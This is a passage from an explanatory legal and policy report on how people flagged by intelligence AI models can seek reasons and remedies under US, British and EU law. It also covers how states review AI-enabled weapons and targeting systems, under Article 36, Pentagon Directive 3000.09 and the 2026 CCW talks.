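Overseers like the CTIVD choose which programs to examine. A person harmed by a system wants an answer about one decision, and usually has to go to court to get it.

Suppose an engineer is a French citizen who lives in Chicago as a permanent resident and travels a lot for work. An American intelligence agency runs a model that compares people's phone and travel records with those of known terrorist couriers, and it gives her a high score. An analyst looks at the score and agrees, so the agency puts her on a watchlist and shares her name with allies. Over the next year, border police in Brussels keep pulling her aside, Britain refuses her entry, and an airline in Chicago won't let her board, but nobody mentions the model to her.

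### Asking for the file

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from US federal agencies and sue if they refuse. Three of its nine exemptions matter most here. Exemption 1 covers information that is "in fact properly classified". Exemption 3 covers information that other statutes keep secret, including intelligence sources and methods. Exemption 7(E) protects law enforcement techniques.

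An agency can also refuse to confirm or deny that it has any records, which lawyers call a Glomar response. The NSA gave that answer to a request about its use of AI, according to the letters in MuckRock's *NSA for Records on the Use of AI Learning in Data Analysis*. Six intelligence agencies gave it when a privacy group asked about surveillance of 48 current and former members of the congressional intelligence committees, as the D.C. Circuit (2025) recounted. The engineer should expect the same answer. If an agency told innocent travelers that it had no records on them, real couriers who didn't get that assurance could infer that it may have records on them.

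People who request only their own records may still be refused. In *Magassa v. TSA*, according to FOIA Advisor's summary, a judge let the Transportation Security Administration withhold records about the requester.

Judges may read disputed documents in private, but they often decline to. *Court opinions issued Feb. 4, 2026* (Mulvey, 2026) describes the case of a woman who wanted records of her mother's work for the CIA, some more than 50 years old. The judge found the agency's reasons for secrecy plausible and did not read the records.

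In September 2026, a New York judge was more demanding about a legal memo behind American strikes on boats. According to the ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale* (2026), the judge found that the Pentagon had treated the memo as its "working law" and ordered the government to let the court read it in private. A written rule on when analysts may act on a model's score could also count as working law. But the doctrine only defeats claims that a document is confidential advice, so an agency could still withhold a properly classified rule.

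Civilian agencies find it harder to withhold everything. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) cited Exemption 7(E) when it refused to release the data it uses to train and test algorithms that pick tax returns for audit (Tax Notes, 2024). The publisher of Tax Notes later sued the IRS over "data cards" for its AI models. On 14 October 2026 a judge granted only part of the agency's motion to end the case, according to the Justice Department's *Court Decisions Overview*. The IRS had to defend its secrecy as a law enforcement matter, whereas an intelligence agency can usually rely on Exemptions 1 and 3 as well.

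### Suing over a watchlist

A federal judge in Oregon ruled in 2014 that the US procedure for challenging a place on the No Fly List was unconstitutional. The government revised the procedure in 2015, and citizens and permanent residents can now find out whether they are on the list. Some also get an unclassified summary of the reasons. The engineer qualifies because of her residence permit. If she were applying for a visa from abroad, the consulate could refuse her on security grounds without giving a reason, and American courts would barely review the refusal.

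To sue over the surveillance itself, she would have to show that the agency had harmed her. Ahmad Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, had unusually good evidence for such a claim. In 2015 The Intercept published leaked NSA slides about SKYNET, a program that searched Pakistani phone records for people whose movements and calls resembled those of couriers. The slides presented Zaidan as the program's highest-scoring match and labeled him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denies. His job was to travel and meet militants, so the program may have picked up a real pattern that led to the wrong conclusion.

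Zaidan sued, arguing that the United States had put him on a list of people to kill. A judge in Washington dismissed his claims in 2018 because a SKYNET match did not show that he was on such a list. His fellow plaintiff, the American journalist Bilal Abdul Kareem, said he had narrowly escaped five air strikes in Syria. The judge let Kareem's claims proceed but dismissed them in 2019 after the government invoked the state secrets privilege.

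The state secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence from a lawsuit when disclosure would endanger national security. The Supreme Court established its modern form in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after a bomber testing secret equipment crashed and killed three civilian engineers. Their widows asked for the accident report, and the justices accepted the Air Force's refusal without reading the report. The report, which became public decades later, described poor maintenance and contained very little about the equipment.

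The U.S. Supreme Court case *Federal Bureau of Investigation v. Fazaga* (2022) concerned a suit by Muslims who said the FBI had spied on them because of their religion. The trial judge dismissed the religious claims under the state secrets privilege because hearing them would risk disclosing secrets. On appeal, the plaintiffs relied on a surveillance statute that lets a judge examine material in private to decide whether the government obtained it lawfully. The appeals court held that this procedure displaced the privilege.

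The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, partly because the statute does not mention state secrets. Howe, in *Government can invoke state secrets privilege in lawsuit alleging unlawful surveillance*, calls the ruling narrow because it left open broader questions about the statute. Even so, if Congress wants judges to read a military AI targeting system's logs in private, it should state explicitly that the privilege does not apply.

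The privilege can also end a case whose main facts are already public. Khaled El-Masri, a German citizen whom the CIA seized by mistake and held in Afghanistan, lost his American lawsuit in 2007 because the government could not defend itself without revealing secrets. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights ordered Macedonia, which had handed him over to the CIA, to pay him €60,000.

### Recent cases about military and intelligence AI

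Several lawsuits since 2024 have directly concerned military or intelligence AI, but organizations brought them, and none alleges that a model singled someone out. The ACLU (2024) sued the NSA to obtain its internal studies of how it uses AI. Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership’s Records* (2026) describes a suit on behalf of The War Horse, a military news site. On 31 July 2026 the site requested records of how Hegseth and other senior officials use generative AI, partly to learn whether they had typed classified material into commercial tools. It sued in September because the department had missed the legal deadline to produce the records.

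A lawsuit about air pollution brought out a disclosure about the Pentagon's use of AI. The NAACP, a civil rights group, had sued over gas turbines that power a data center in Mississippi owned by Elon Musk's xAI. In June 2026 the Justice Department asked the judge to dismiss the case on national security grounds. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer declared that the Pentagon uses a government edition of xAI's Grok model for "targeting" and "intelligence".

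The government would probably have answered a freedom-of-information request for the same fact with a Glomar response, refusing to confirm or deny that relevant records exist. Here it disclosed the fact voluntarily to win a case. Under American case law, an agency cannot keep refusing to confirm what it has officially acknowledged, so the declaration may help later requesters.

Anthropic's two suits were partly about the right to reasons. The D.C. Circuit rejected its due-process claim because the Pentagon had promptly notified the company, explained the exclusion and given it a fair chance to object. The purchasing statute requires these steps, though an agency may delay the notice in an emergency. A supplier that loses a contract can therefore be entitled to fuller reasons than most people on a watchlist are.

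In the California case, Judge Lin wrote that the "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" (quoted in Ahmadi, 2026, *Judge Says Pentagon Illegally Blacklisted Anthropic*). She could reach that conclusion because Anthropic had taken part in the negotiations and had the emails. The engineer has no comparable evidence about what happened inside the agency.

### Closed hearings in Britain

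Britain lets some of these cases go ahead by excluding the person concerned from part of the hearing. The Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC), which Parliament created in 1997, hears challenges to immigration decisions that depend on secret evidence. The engineer and her lawyers would have to leave for the closed part. A special advocate, a barrister with security clearance, would stay to argue on her behalf. The Justice and Security Act 2013 extended this arrangement to ordinary civil claims, such as a suit for damages against an intelligence agency.

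She would be better off than Kareem, because judges would read the evidence and a special advocate would challenge it. But once special advocates have read the secret file, they generally need the tribunal's permission to discuss the case with the people they represent. If the model scored her highly because of four short trips to Tunis, she could explain in a minute that one of her clients has a factory there, but the special advocate may not know about the factory and may be unable to ask her about the trips.

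British judges have softened this rule for the most serious cases. In 2009 the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled that people under control orders, which could confine them to their homes for much of the day, must be told enough about the allegations to instruct their special advocates. If the government won't disclose that much, it cannot rely on the allegation. Two years later the Supreme Court refused to extend this protection to an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance. Someone merely refused entry at the British border probably wouldn't get it either.

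AI adds a practical problem for special advocates, who have complained for years that they have no realistic way to call expert witnesses. A barrister can ask how often a model is wrong, but needs someone with a security clearance who understands machine learning to judge the answer.

### The essence of the grounds

The EU's Court of Justice set a minimum standard for disclosing reasons in *ZZ v Secretary of State for the Home Department* in June 2013. ZZ, a dual French and Algerian national, had lived in Britain for about 15 years when the government refused to let him back in. The Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC) gave most of its reasons for upholding the refusal in a closed judgment that he could not read. Britain was still in the EU, so he could rely on EU citizens' right to live in another member state.

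The judges held that a state must normally give the person the full grounds for its decision. If it claims that disclosure would harm its security, it must prove this to a court that can examine all the material and may not presume the claim is true. Even when the claim succeeds, the person must learn the essence of the grounds. The state may withhold the evidence if disclosing it would endanger security, for example by exposing an informant.

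*ZZ* was itself a national security case, so it applies directly to the field, but it protects people only where EU law gives them a right. That includes some visa applicants. In 2020 the Court ruled that a country that refuses a visa because another member state objected must name that state, which at least tells the applicant where to complain, and, where appropriate, give the essence of the reasons for the objection.

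The difference between grounds and evidence matters a lot for AI. A government could tell the engineer that it suspects her of carrying messages for a particular group without disclosing that the suspicion began with a model's score. She would know the accusation but not that she should challenge the model's error rate.

### Self-learning systems and air passengers

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) dealt more directly with the model. It concerned the EU's Passenger Name Record Directive, under which airlines send booking data to a police unit in each country. The unit's software compares every passenger with databases and with "pre-determined" criteria meant to identify people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. A Belgian human rights group challenged the Belgian law implementing the directive.

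The judges upheld the directive but read it narrowly. According to figures they cited, officials found that about five in six of the people the software flagged in 2018 and 2019 were false matches. The judges required an official to review every match individually before anyone acted on it.

They also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weight of each criterion, without human intervention or review. According to *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, they did so because such technology is opaque, so nobody may be able to tell why it flagged a particular person. A passenger who cannot learn the reason cannot challenge it effectively in court, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees an effective remedy.

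An article on Verfassungsblog (2023) calls the scope of the ban debatable. The ban covers a model that keeps adjusting itself after each flight. A border agency could argue that a model is lawful if engineers train it once, check it and then freeze it, because it does not change its own criteria. But a frozen neural network can be just as hard to explain, so the judges' concern about opacity applies to it even if the ban does not.

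The ban does not extend to intelligence agencies that use their own data, because it rests on the judges' reading of the word "pre-determined" in one directive. The judges also held that Belgium could not let its intelligence services use data collected under the directive for general monitoring. The argument about remedies applies wherever the Charter does, because a court cannot review a match that nobody can explain.

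A less noticed part of the judgment says that authorities need not show a passenger the criteria at the administrative stage, but must enable the passenger to understand how the criteria and software work, so that they can decide whether to sue. In court, both the judge and the passenger must be able to examine the criteria. The judgment allows an exception to the passenger's access when state security is at stake, but cites *ZZ*, which still entitles the passenger to the essence of the grounds.

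### When an explanation collides with a secret

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, began when a mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment had found her a poor credit risk. An Austrian court held in October 2019 that the credit company, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had not explained the result properly. The company argued that trade secrets protected it. The information it had given CK suggested that her credit was very good, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

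A court expert wanted the company to disclose CK's data, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and a year of comparable scores. The Court of Justice held that EU data protection law gives people a genuine right to an explanation, but that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step satisfies it, because most people could not understand them. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, however complex they are. It could, for instance, tell CK how different data about her would have changed the result.

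If the company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the protected information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The judges rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when a business secret was at risk, because a state may not decide the outcome in advance.

The standard for a good explanation applies easily to security cases, even closed ones, because special advocates need reasons they can understand as much as phone customers do. Telling people what would have changed the result is riskier in security cases, because couriers could use that information to avoid detection, just as smugglers could use the border force's explanations.

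Weighing disclosure against secrecy also carries over to national security cases, and *ZZ* already requires something similar. The weighing would be less equal, though, because a judge can estimate what a competitor would gain from a credit formula but will hesitate to contradict an intelligence chief who predicts that disclosure would cost lives. The rule against fixing the outcome in advance is the hardest to carry over, because data protection law leaves out some national security work altogether and lets legislatures restrict access on security grounds, as long as the restrictions are necessary and proportionate.

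The right to an explanation also applies only to decisions "based solely on automated processing", so an agency will argue that an analyst decided. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a score can itself be such a decision if the person using it relies on it heavily. An agency may therefore still owe an explanation if its analyst approves nearly every high score.

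### What the engineer can win

| Route | Who reads the secret evidence | Best realistic result |
|---|---|---|
| US freedom-of-information suit | The judge, if willing | Some documents |
| US No Fly List challenge | Officials, then judges | Removal from the list |
| US suit over surveillance | Perhaps the judge, unless the privilege ends the case | Damages or a court order, rarely |
| SIAC in Britain | The tribunal and a special advocate | A fresh decision on entry |
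| Court in an EU country | The judge | The essence of the grounds and cancellation of the decision |

A Belgian court order telling the police to stop searching her would not remove the American entry, and allies that had copied that entry might keep their copies. Governments can also try to end a case by granting what the person sued for. The US government removed Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, from the No Fly List while he was suing and argued that nothing was left to decide. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in 2024 that his case could continue, because the government had not shown that it would not list him again for the same reasons.

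### A state that will not say and a system that cannot

Even if the agency gave up all its secrecy and handed the engineer her phone records, the model's weights and her score of 0.93, she would not know why the score was high. The weights contain no written reasons she could dispute, and software meant to explain such models can mislead. If the data were wrong, her lawyer could show that, but if they were right, the lawyer would have no stated reason to rebut.

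Suppose the agency replaced the model with a checklist that flags anyone who makes four short trips to Tunis, pays cash and changes phones each time. Anybody could explain the result in one sentence, but the agency could still classify that explanation.

When an official declines to give reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the official is protecting a good reason or has nothing beyond the score. A judge who reads the file can find out, so closed hearings are useful even when the person affected learns little. But a judge with full access to an unexplainable model still cannot learn why it produced the score, just as the engineer could not explain her 0.93.

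A judge can understand a model's error rates without knowing how the model works, and the agency can disclose them in a closed hearing without revealing what the model looks for. For example, a model might scan ten million people, of whom 100 are couriers, and catch 90 of them while wrongly flagging one innocent person in a thousand. It would then flag about 10,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged would be couriers.

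The individual review that the Court required for air passengers goes further, if officials do it properly. An analyst who treats the score only as a lead, checks the Tunis trips and writes down the findings produces reasons that do not depend on the model. The state may still refuse to share those reasons with the engineer, but a judge could review them.

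## How states review new weapons for legality

International humanitarian law requires most states to check whether a new weapon is legal before anyone uses it. This duty comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The check, called a weapons review, is the closest military counterpart to the testing and documentation that the EU AI Act requires of civilian developers.

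Suppose the army in the earlier example plans to install its vehicle-spotting image model in a loitering munition, a small armed drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. After launch, the drone would select and engage vehicles without further human intervention, which would make it an autonomous weapon system.

### What triggers a review

Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether using it would, in some or all circumstances, break the Protocol or any other international law that binds the state. The drafters left the key terms undefined, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) reports that states and scholars disagree considerably about them.

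On the usual reading, "means" covers equipment that forces use with weapons, and "method" covers how they fight with them. "New" means new to the state. An army that buys a munition another country has used for years must still review it. The seller's approval does not satisfy this requirement, partly because the two states may have joined different treaties.

The armed drone clearly needs a review. The image model alone is a harder case, because it only suggests vehicles to analysts. Buchan calls such tools decision-support systems and contrasts them with systems that make and carry out decisions themselves. Government lawyers could disagree about whether the model is part of the army's way of attacking or just office software. Each state decides for itself and need not disclose its answer, much as an agency can rely on the AI Act's exclusion without announcing it.

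The duty to review a weapon starts while the state is still studying it, earlier than most duties in the AI Act, which take effect when a company sells a system or someone first uses it. After an early review, engineers can still change the design. By the time of adoption, the ministry has paid for the weapon and the army is waiting for it, so refusing it is much harder.

### The questions in order

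Reviewers assess a weapon's normal, expected use, not every possible misuse. A rifle passes even though a soldier could shoot a prisoner with it. Approving a weapon therefore does not mean that any particular attack with it is lawful. If an approved drone hits a vehicle driven by a farmer, the review will not have considered that strike.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization that promotes the Geneva Conventions, published a guide to these reviews in 2006. Its questions are ordered roughly from the most specific rule to the most general.

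Reviewers first check whether the weapon is banned outright. Treaties prohibit chemical weapons, lasers designed to blind, and weapons that injure mainly with fragments that X-rays cannot detect. The bans that apply depend on the treaties the state has joined. More than 100 states have renounced cluster munitions, for example, but the United States and Russia have not. No treaty bans autonomous weapons as such, so an autonomous drone passes this step unless its warhead falls under one of the older bans.

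The second question is whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, meaning injuries beyond what its military purpose requires. Reviewers compare the injuries it causes with those caused by alternative weapons. Using an AI model to aim the weapon does not affect this question, because the warhead stays the same.

Reviewers then ask whether the weapon is indiscriminate. Forces must be able to direct it at a specific military target and limit its effects as the law requires. This is the difficult question for the drone, and to answer it reviewers need to know how often the model mistakes an ambulance or a farm truck for an army vehicle, and in what conditions. The model also misses half of all vehicles in fog, but this does not make the weapon indiscriminate, since the drone does not harm a truck it overlooks.

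The Protocol also prohibits methods and means of warfare that are intended, or may be expected, to cause "widespread, long-term and severe" damage to the natural environment. The damage must meet all three conditions, and damage from a small drone will not.

The last question concerns the Martens clause, named after the Russian diplomat who proposed it in 1899. Where no treaty covers a case, the clause protects people under the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Campaigners argue that letting a machine decide to kill violates both. Some governments reply that the clause is only a reminder that customary law still applies and cannot by itself make a weapon unlawful. A reviewer who agrees with these governments will rarely reject a weapon at this step.

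Goussac and Liivoja point out in *Legal Reviews of Military AI* that an AI system may also raise questions of human rights law if forces use it outside armed conflict, and of the law on the use of force if it informs a decision to act in self-defense. Most reviewers have trained on bullets and bombs, which seldom raise these questions.

### Who reviews, and with what conditions

Article 36 does not require a review committee. According to Buchan, some states have standing committees, others could convene reviewers case by case, and a single defense ministry official or even a commander advised by a lawyer can conduct the review. In Britain, military lawyers at the defense ministry's doctrine center carry out the reviews. Sweden has a standing delegation that also draws on medical and technical experts.

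Reviewers must know the law and understand the weapon well enough to read its test results and technical specifications, though they need not be engineers. They may have to consult the company that built it. Buchan doubts that a commander in the field could understand a complex AI system this well, since the people who could explain it may be unavailable.

The Protocol does not require any reviewer to come from outside the government, and most reviewers work for the ministry that wants the weapon. They may still resist pressure to approve it, but they are not independent overseers, even if they hold security clearances.

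A review can end in approval, refusal or approval with conditions. For the drone, the reviewers might allow attacks only on vehicles, in clear weather, in areas that civilians have left and within 30 minutes of launch, and require that an operator be able to call off the dive. The ministry would then write these limits into the operating manual, the training course and the orders that tell soldiers when they may fire. Goussac and Liivoja argue that a robust review of an AI system has to identify such conditions, because the system's lawfulness often depends more on how forces use it than on its design.

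A condition on a weapon's approval protects people only if soldiers follow it, and someone has to be able to check afterwards whether they did. If the drone logged its position, the weather and the time since launch, an investigator could compare a strike with the conditions of the approval, but Article 36 does not require such a log.

### Whether the duty binds every state

More than 170 states, including Russia and China, have joined the Protocol, but the United States, Israel, India and Pakistan have not. The duty applies to them only if it is also customary law, which binds states regardless of which treaties they have joined, or if it follows from another treaty.

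Custom rests on what states do and on their belief that the law requires it. When nearly every state has joined a treaty, it is hard to tell from their conduct what they would consider binding without it, a difficulty that lawyers call the Baxter paradox. International courts have sometimes treated very wide membership as evidence of custom. The case for custom is stronger if successive treaties contain the rule, and the St. Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned small exploding bullets, contained a forerunner of the duty to review new weapons.

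The evidence that customary law requires these reviews is weak, and Buchan sees two problems with the argument. First, few treaty members comply, since fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct reviews. Second, the conduct of states outside the treaty deserves particular weight, and the United States reviews weapons only as a matter of policy, saying that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Israel calls reviews the best instrument for ensuring that its weapons are lawful, but has not accepted an obligation to conduct them.

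The count of fewer than 20 states dates from 2019, and Buchan still relied on it in 2026. It presumably includes the United States and Israel, which are not members of the Protocol, so at most about one in ten members is known to meet the obligation. The true share could be larger, because outsiders cannot tell a state that reviews its weapons in secret from one that never does.

The alternative basis for the duty to review new weapons is Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, known as Common Article 1 because all four conventions contain it. It obliges states "to respect and to ensure respect" for the conventions, which every state has joined. The ICRC said in 2019 that the duty to review also follows from this article. Goussac and Liivoja agree, reasoning that a state fails to take a reasonable step to prevent violations if it fields an AI system without asking whether the system can be used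 lawfully.

This argument is more persuasive than the one from customary law. It concerns a state's control of its own forces, which is the least disputed part of Common Article 1, and it doesn't depend on how many governments comply. But the resulting duty differs from the one in Article 36. Buchan considers it narrower, while Goussac and Liivoja stress the ways it is broader.

| | Article 36 | Common Article 1 |
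|---|---|---|
| States it binds | More than 170 | All |
| What a state must examine | New weapons, means and methods of warfare | Potentially any military capability |
| When | From first study to adoption | Before fielding, and possibly again if the system changes |
| Law it must apply | All international law that binds the state | International humanitarian law |

The second column matters more for the image model, because a lawyer who thinks the model is not a "means of warfare" could still conclude that the army must check it before analysts use it to pick targets. The wider scope would also suit software that keeps changing after a review, a problem that machine learning makes much worse.

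### American practice under Directive 3000.09

The United States denies that treaty or customary law requires it to review new weapons, but it has published more about its procedure than most states that accept such a duty. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), the United States was the first government to publish so detailed a policy on autonomy in weapons when the Pentagon issued its 2012 directive. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is a later version of that directive, number 3000.09.

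Military lawyers write the legal review that Pentagon policy requires for every weapon the department acquires. Autonomous weapons also need senior officials' approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest military officer, must approve both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve development, and the under secretary for acquisition must also approve fielding. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator with Anthropic, is the under secretary for research and engineering.

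The officials check more than legality. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and testers must try the weapon against an enemy who adapts. The weapon's technology and data sources must be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". This is a transparency duty, but it is owed to the department's own staff.

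The directive does not ban any weapons outright, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that US policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to many news reports. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) found no reports that American forces had deployed offensive weapons of this kind, but also no direct denial from the Pentagon.

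#### Systems that escape the senior review

Several kinds of weapon do not need the senior approvals but still need a legal review. They include supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks by shooting at incoming objects. The largest group is semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

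The US Army would need both approvals if it planned to let the drone hunt by itself. It would need neither if it intended an operator to confirm each vehicle and gave the drone no autonomous mode, even though the hardware and much of the software could be the same. Just Security describes a comparable real case, the Altius drone made by the American company Anduril. The Altius can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack.

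The phrase "specific target groups" is also open to interpretation. The directive's examples include a particular formation of enemy tanks. In a scenario from Just Security, a swarm of drones is launched at such a formation, which scatters before they arrive. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the commander selected.

An auditor could investigate how the Pentagon decides which weapons are exempt from senior review. The directive requires the under secretary for acquisition to make sure that officials document each exemption decision, both before development and before fielding. Those records would show how many weapons had avoided senior review and on what grounds, without revealing how any of them works. The directive does not call for publishing the records.

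Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 version of the directive, told reporters that it did not cover science and technology work, according to the defense news site Breaking Defense. An American project can therefore get further before senior officials see it than the word "study" in Article 36 would suggest. The directive also leaves out systems that are not weapons, which appears to include software that only recommends targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. On that view, the targeting chain around the image model might need approval even if the munition were an ordinary missile.

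#### Waivers and the overdue update

The deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Human Rights Watch welcomed the 2023 version's new design and review requirements but criticized it for keeping the waiver and leaving key terms ambiguous.

Congress has since required the defense secretary to notify the defense committees of each waiver within 30 days, according to AGORA's unofficial copy of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The notice must include the reason for the waiver, its expected duration and a description of the weapon. It must be unclassified, though the secretary may add a classified annex. The same section adds legal reviews to the yearly report Congress already receives on lethal autonomous weapons. Legislators are therefore entitled by law to information about reviews that the Protocol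 leaves entirely to governments. How much they learn depends on whether the Pentagon sends them the lawyers' reasoning or only a note that a review took place.

In NSPM-11, the White House ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 by 3 September 2026, with yearly reviews to follow. No updated version is publicly known, so the 2023 text remains the latest one available to the public. If the Pentagon has issued a revision, its notice to the defense committees must describe and explain the change, but the law does not entitle the public to that information.

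### What outsiders can learn about a review

The Protocol does not require states to publish a review or tell other states the result. During the negotiations in the 1970s, some governments wanted an international committee to deal with questionable weapons, but the proposal fell short of the necessary two-thirds majority. However, Article 84 requires members to send each other the laws and regulations they adopt to apply the Protocol, which arguably include the rules for conducting reviews. According to the ICRC's commentary on Article 36, members can also ask about another state's internal procedures.

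Most of what states have released about their weapons reviews describes procedure. Britain published a booklet on its reviews in 2016, and Australia described its process in a paper for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons in 2018. The United States publishes its law of war manual and Directive 3000.09. These documents describe which officials take part and what questions they ask, but rarely what they decided about a named weapon.

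A few of these reviews are public. In 1990 a US Army lawyer reviewed a sniper bullet with a tiny opening at its tip, which made it look like the bullets that expand in the body, banned by agreement among states in 1899. The memo explained that the opening resulted from a manufacturing process that improved accuracy, and concluded that the army could lawfully use the bullet. Readers can check this reasoning, for example by firing the bullet into gelatin. An equally frank public memo about the drone would have to describe when the model confuses farm trucks with army trucks, and the enemy would read it too.

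Goussac and Liivoja propose that states avoid this problem by explaining how they review systems, at what points in a system's life, and against which standards. They accept that states have legitimate reasons to protect the results and technical detail. But no international body verifies what states do with military AI, as inspectors do for nuclear and chemical weapons. Goussac and Liivoja therefore see national reviews as the main way for states to show that their systems can be used lawfully, which requires some openness.

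Publishing a description of the review process would be useful, particularly to allies. A state that learned its partner never reviewed software updates would know to ask about them before relying on the partner's drones. But a description proves only that a government has a process, not that a particular drone went through it or that the reviewers ever refused anything. A rival would have little reason to trust it.

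Governments could publish more about their reviews without helping an enemy. A yearly count of reviews, refusals and conditional approvals reveals nothing about any particular weapon if the state reviews a fair number of them. Naming the weapons that passed would tell an enemy little about systems already on public display, but it could expose secret projects. The conditions attached to approvals are more sensitive, because limiting a weapon to clear weather reveals the same weakness as a poor test result in fog. The strongest objection to publishing counts is probably political. A government that reported 40 reviews and no refusals would face awkward questions, though it could fairly answer that its engineers had dropped bad designs early.

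### The November 2026 conference

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The United Nations had hoped for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. The convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, did not come close to concluding one.

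Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, according to the legal news site Jurist. Most participating governments agreed with them that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. Halfway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Jurist describes the same 98 states more cautiously, as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

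The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so these objections were enough to block a mandate for treaty negotiations. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) and *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (CNA, 2026) both present the outcome as a weak compromise.

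Under that compromise, a group of government experts will draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. Members will decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only when the drafting ends. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the result as a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC said it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate. Thöni has a point, since the experts now have a text to produce and a deadline. But the consensus rule will still apply in 2028, so the governments that objected this time can object again.

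States on both sides of the treaty dispute support weapons reviews. In 2019 the convention's members endorsed eleven guiding principles, one of which repeats the duty in Article 36 almost word for word. The expert group concluded that year that each state was free to choose how to conduct its reviews, and that a voluntary exchange of good practice could help, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. The principles require accountability within a human chain of command, but not records that would let an investigator trace how a weapon chose its target.

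The experts have yet to draft the provisions that could change this. They could borrow from the convention's amended protocol on mines, which already requires its members to report every year on how they are carrying it out. A similar article on autonomous weapons could require each state to report how many it had reviewed and whether the weapons keep logs. In a non-binding framework, the governments most reluctant to report could ignore the article.

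## What AI does to a weapons review

A yearly count of weapons reviews would offer little reassurance if the reviewers could not judge the weapons. The sniper bullet that the US Army approved in 1990 was a simple object, and its reviewer could expect later bullets to behave like the first. The army's image model is harder to review. Lawyers may disagree about whether it needs a review at all, its engineers cannot fully explain why it labels an image as it does, and the version in use later may differ from the one the lawyers approved.

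### Software that suggests targets

The image model needs its own review if it counts as a "means" of warfare. Under a common definition, which Buchan adopts, a "means" is equipment that directly affects a force's offensive capability without being a weapon itself. This includes software that processes information for choosing targets, but not software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate. An army that accepts the definition must therefore review the image model even if it never installs the model in a drone.

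Buchan applies the definition to three systems that Israel has used in Gaza since 2023. Lavender combines data about people and marks suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Gospel marks buildings and other structures. The third system, Where's Daddy?, tracks marked people to their homes, where a strike is more likely to succeed. Officers make the final decision to attack, but Buchan counts all three systems as means of warfare because they help officers find the enemy.

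Lavender's function is partly disputed. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine that it had marked as many as 37,000 people. He reported that the army had adopted its lists after manually checking several hundred names and finding about 90% of them correct, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli military replied that it does not use AI to identify terrorists and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. A military that regards a system as a database has little reason to submit it for legal review as a weapon.

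The American definition is narrower. According to Buchan, the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, and a 1979 Army regulation limits a weapon system to the weapon and the components that directly injure people or damage property. The Pentagon's main targeting software does neither directly, so it would fall outside that definition.

That software is the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that the system puts drone video, radar, satellite images and intelligence reports on one map. In 2024 the version used by Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Computer-vision models draw yellow boxes around possible targets. A user selects one, compares the aircraft or missiles that could hit it, and orders the strike from the same screen. Language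 models, at first Anthropic's Claude, answer questions about the data. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the Iraq war. By September 2026 more than 100,000 personnel were using it (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

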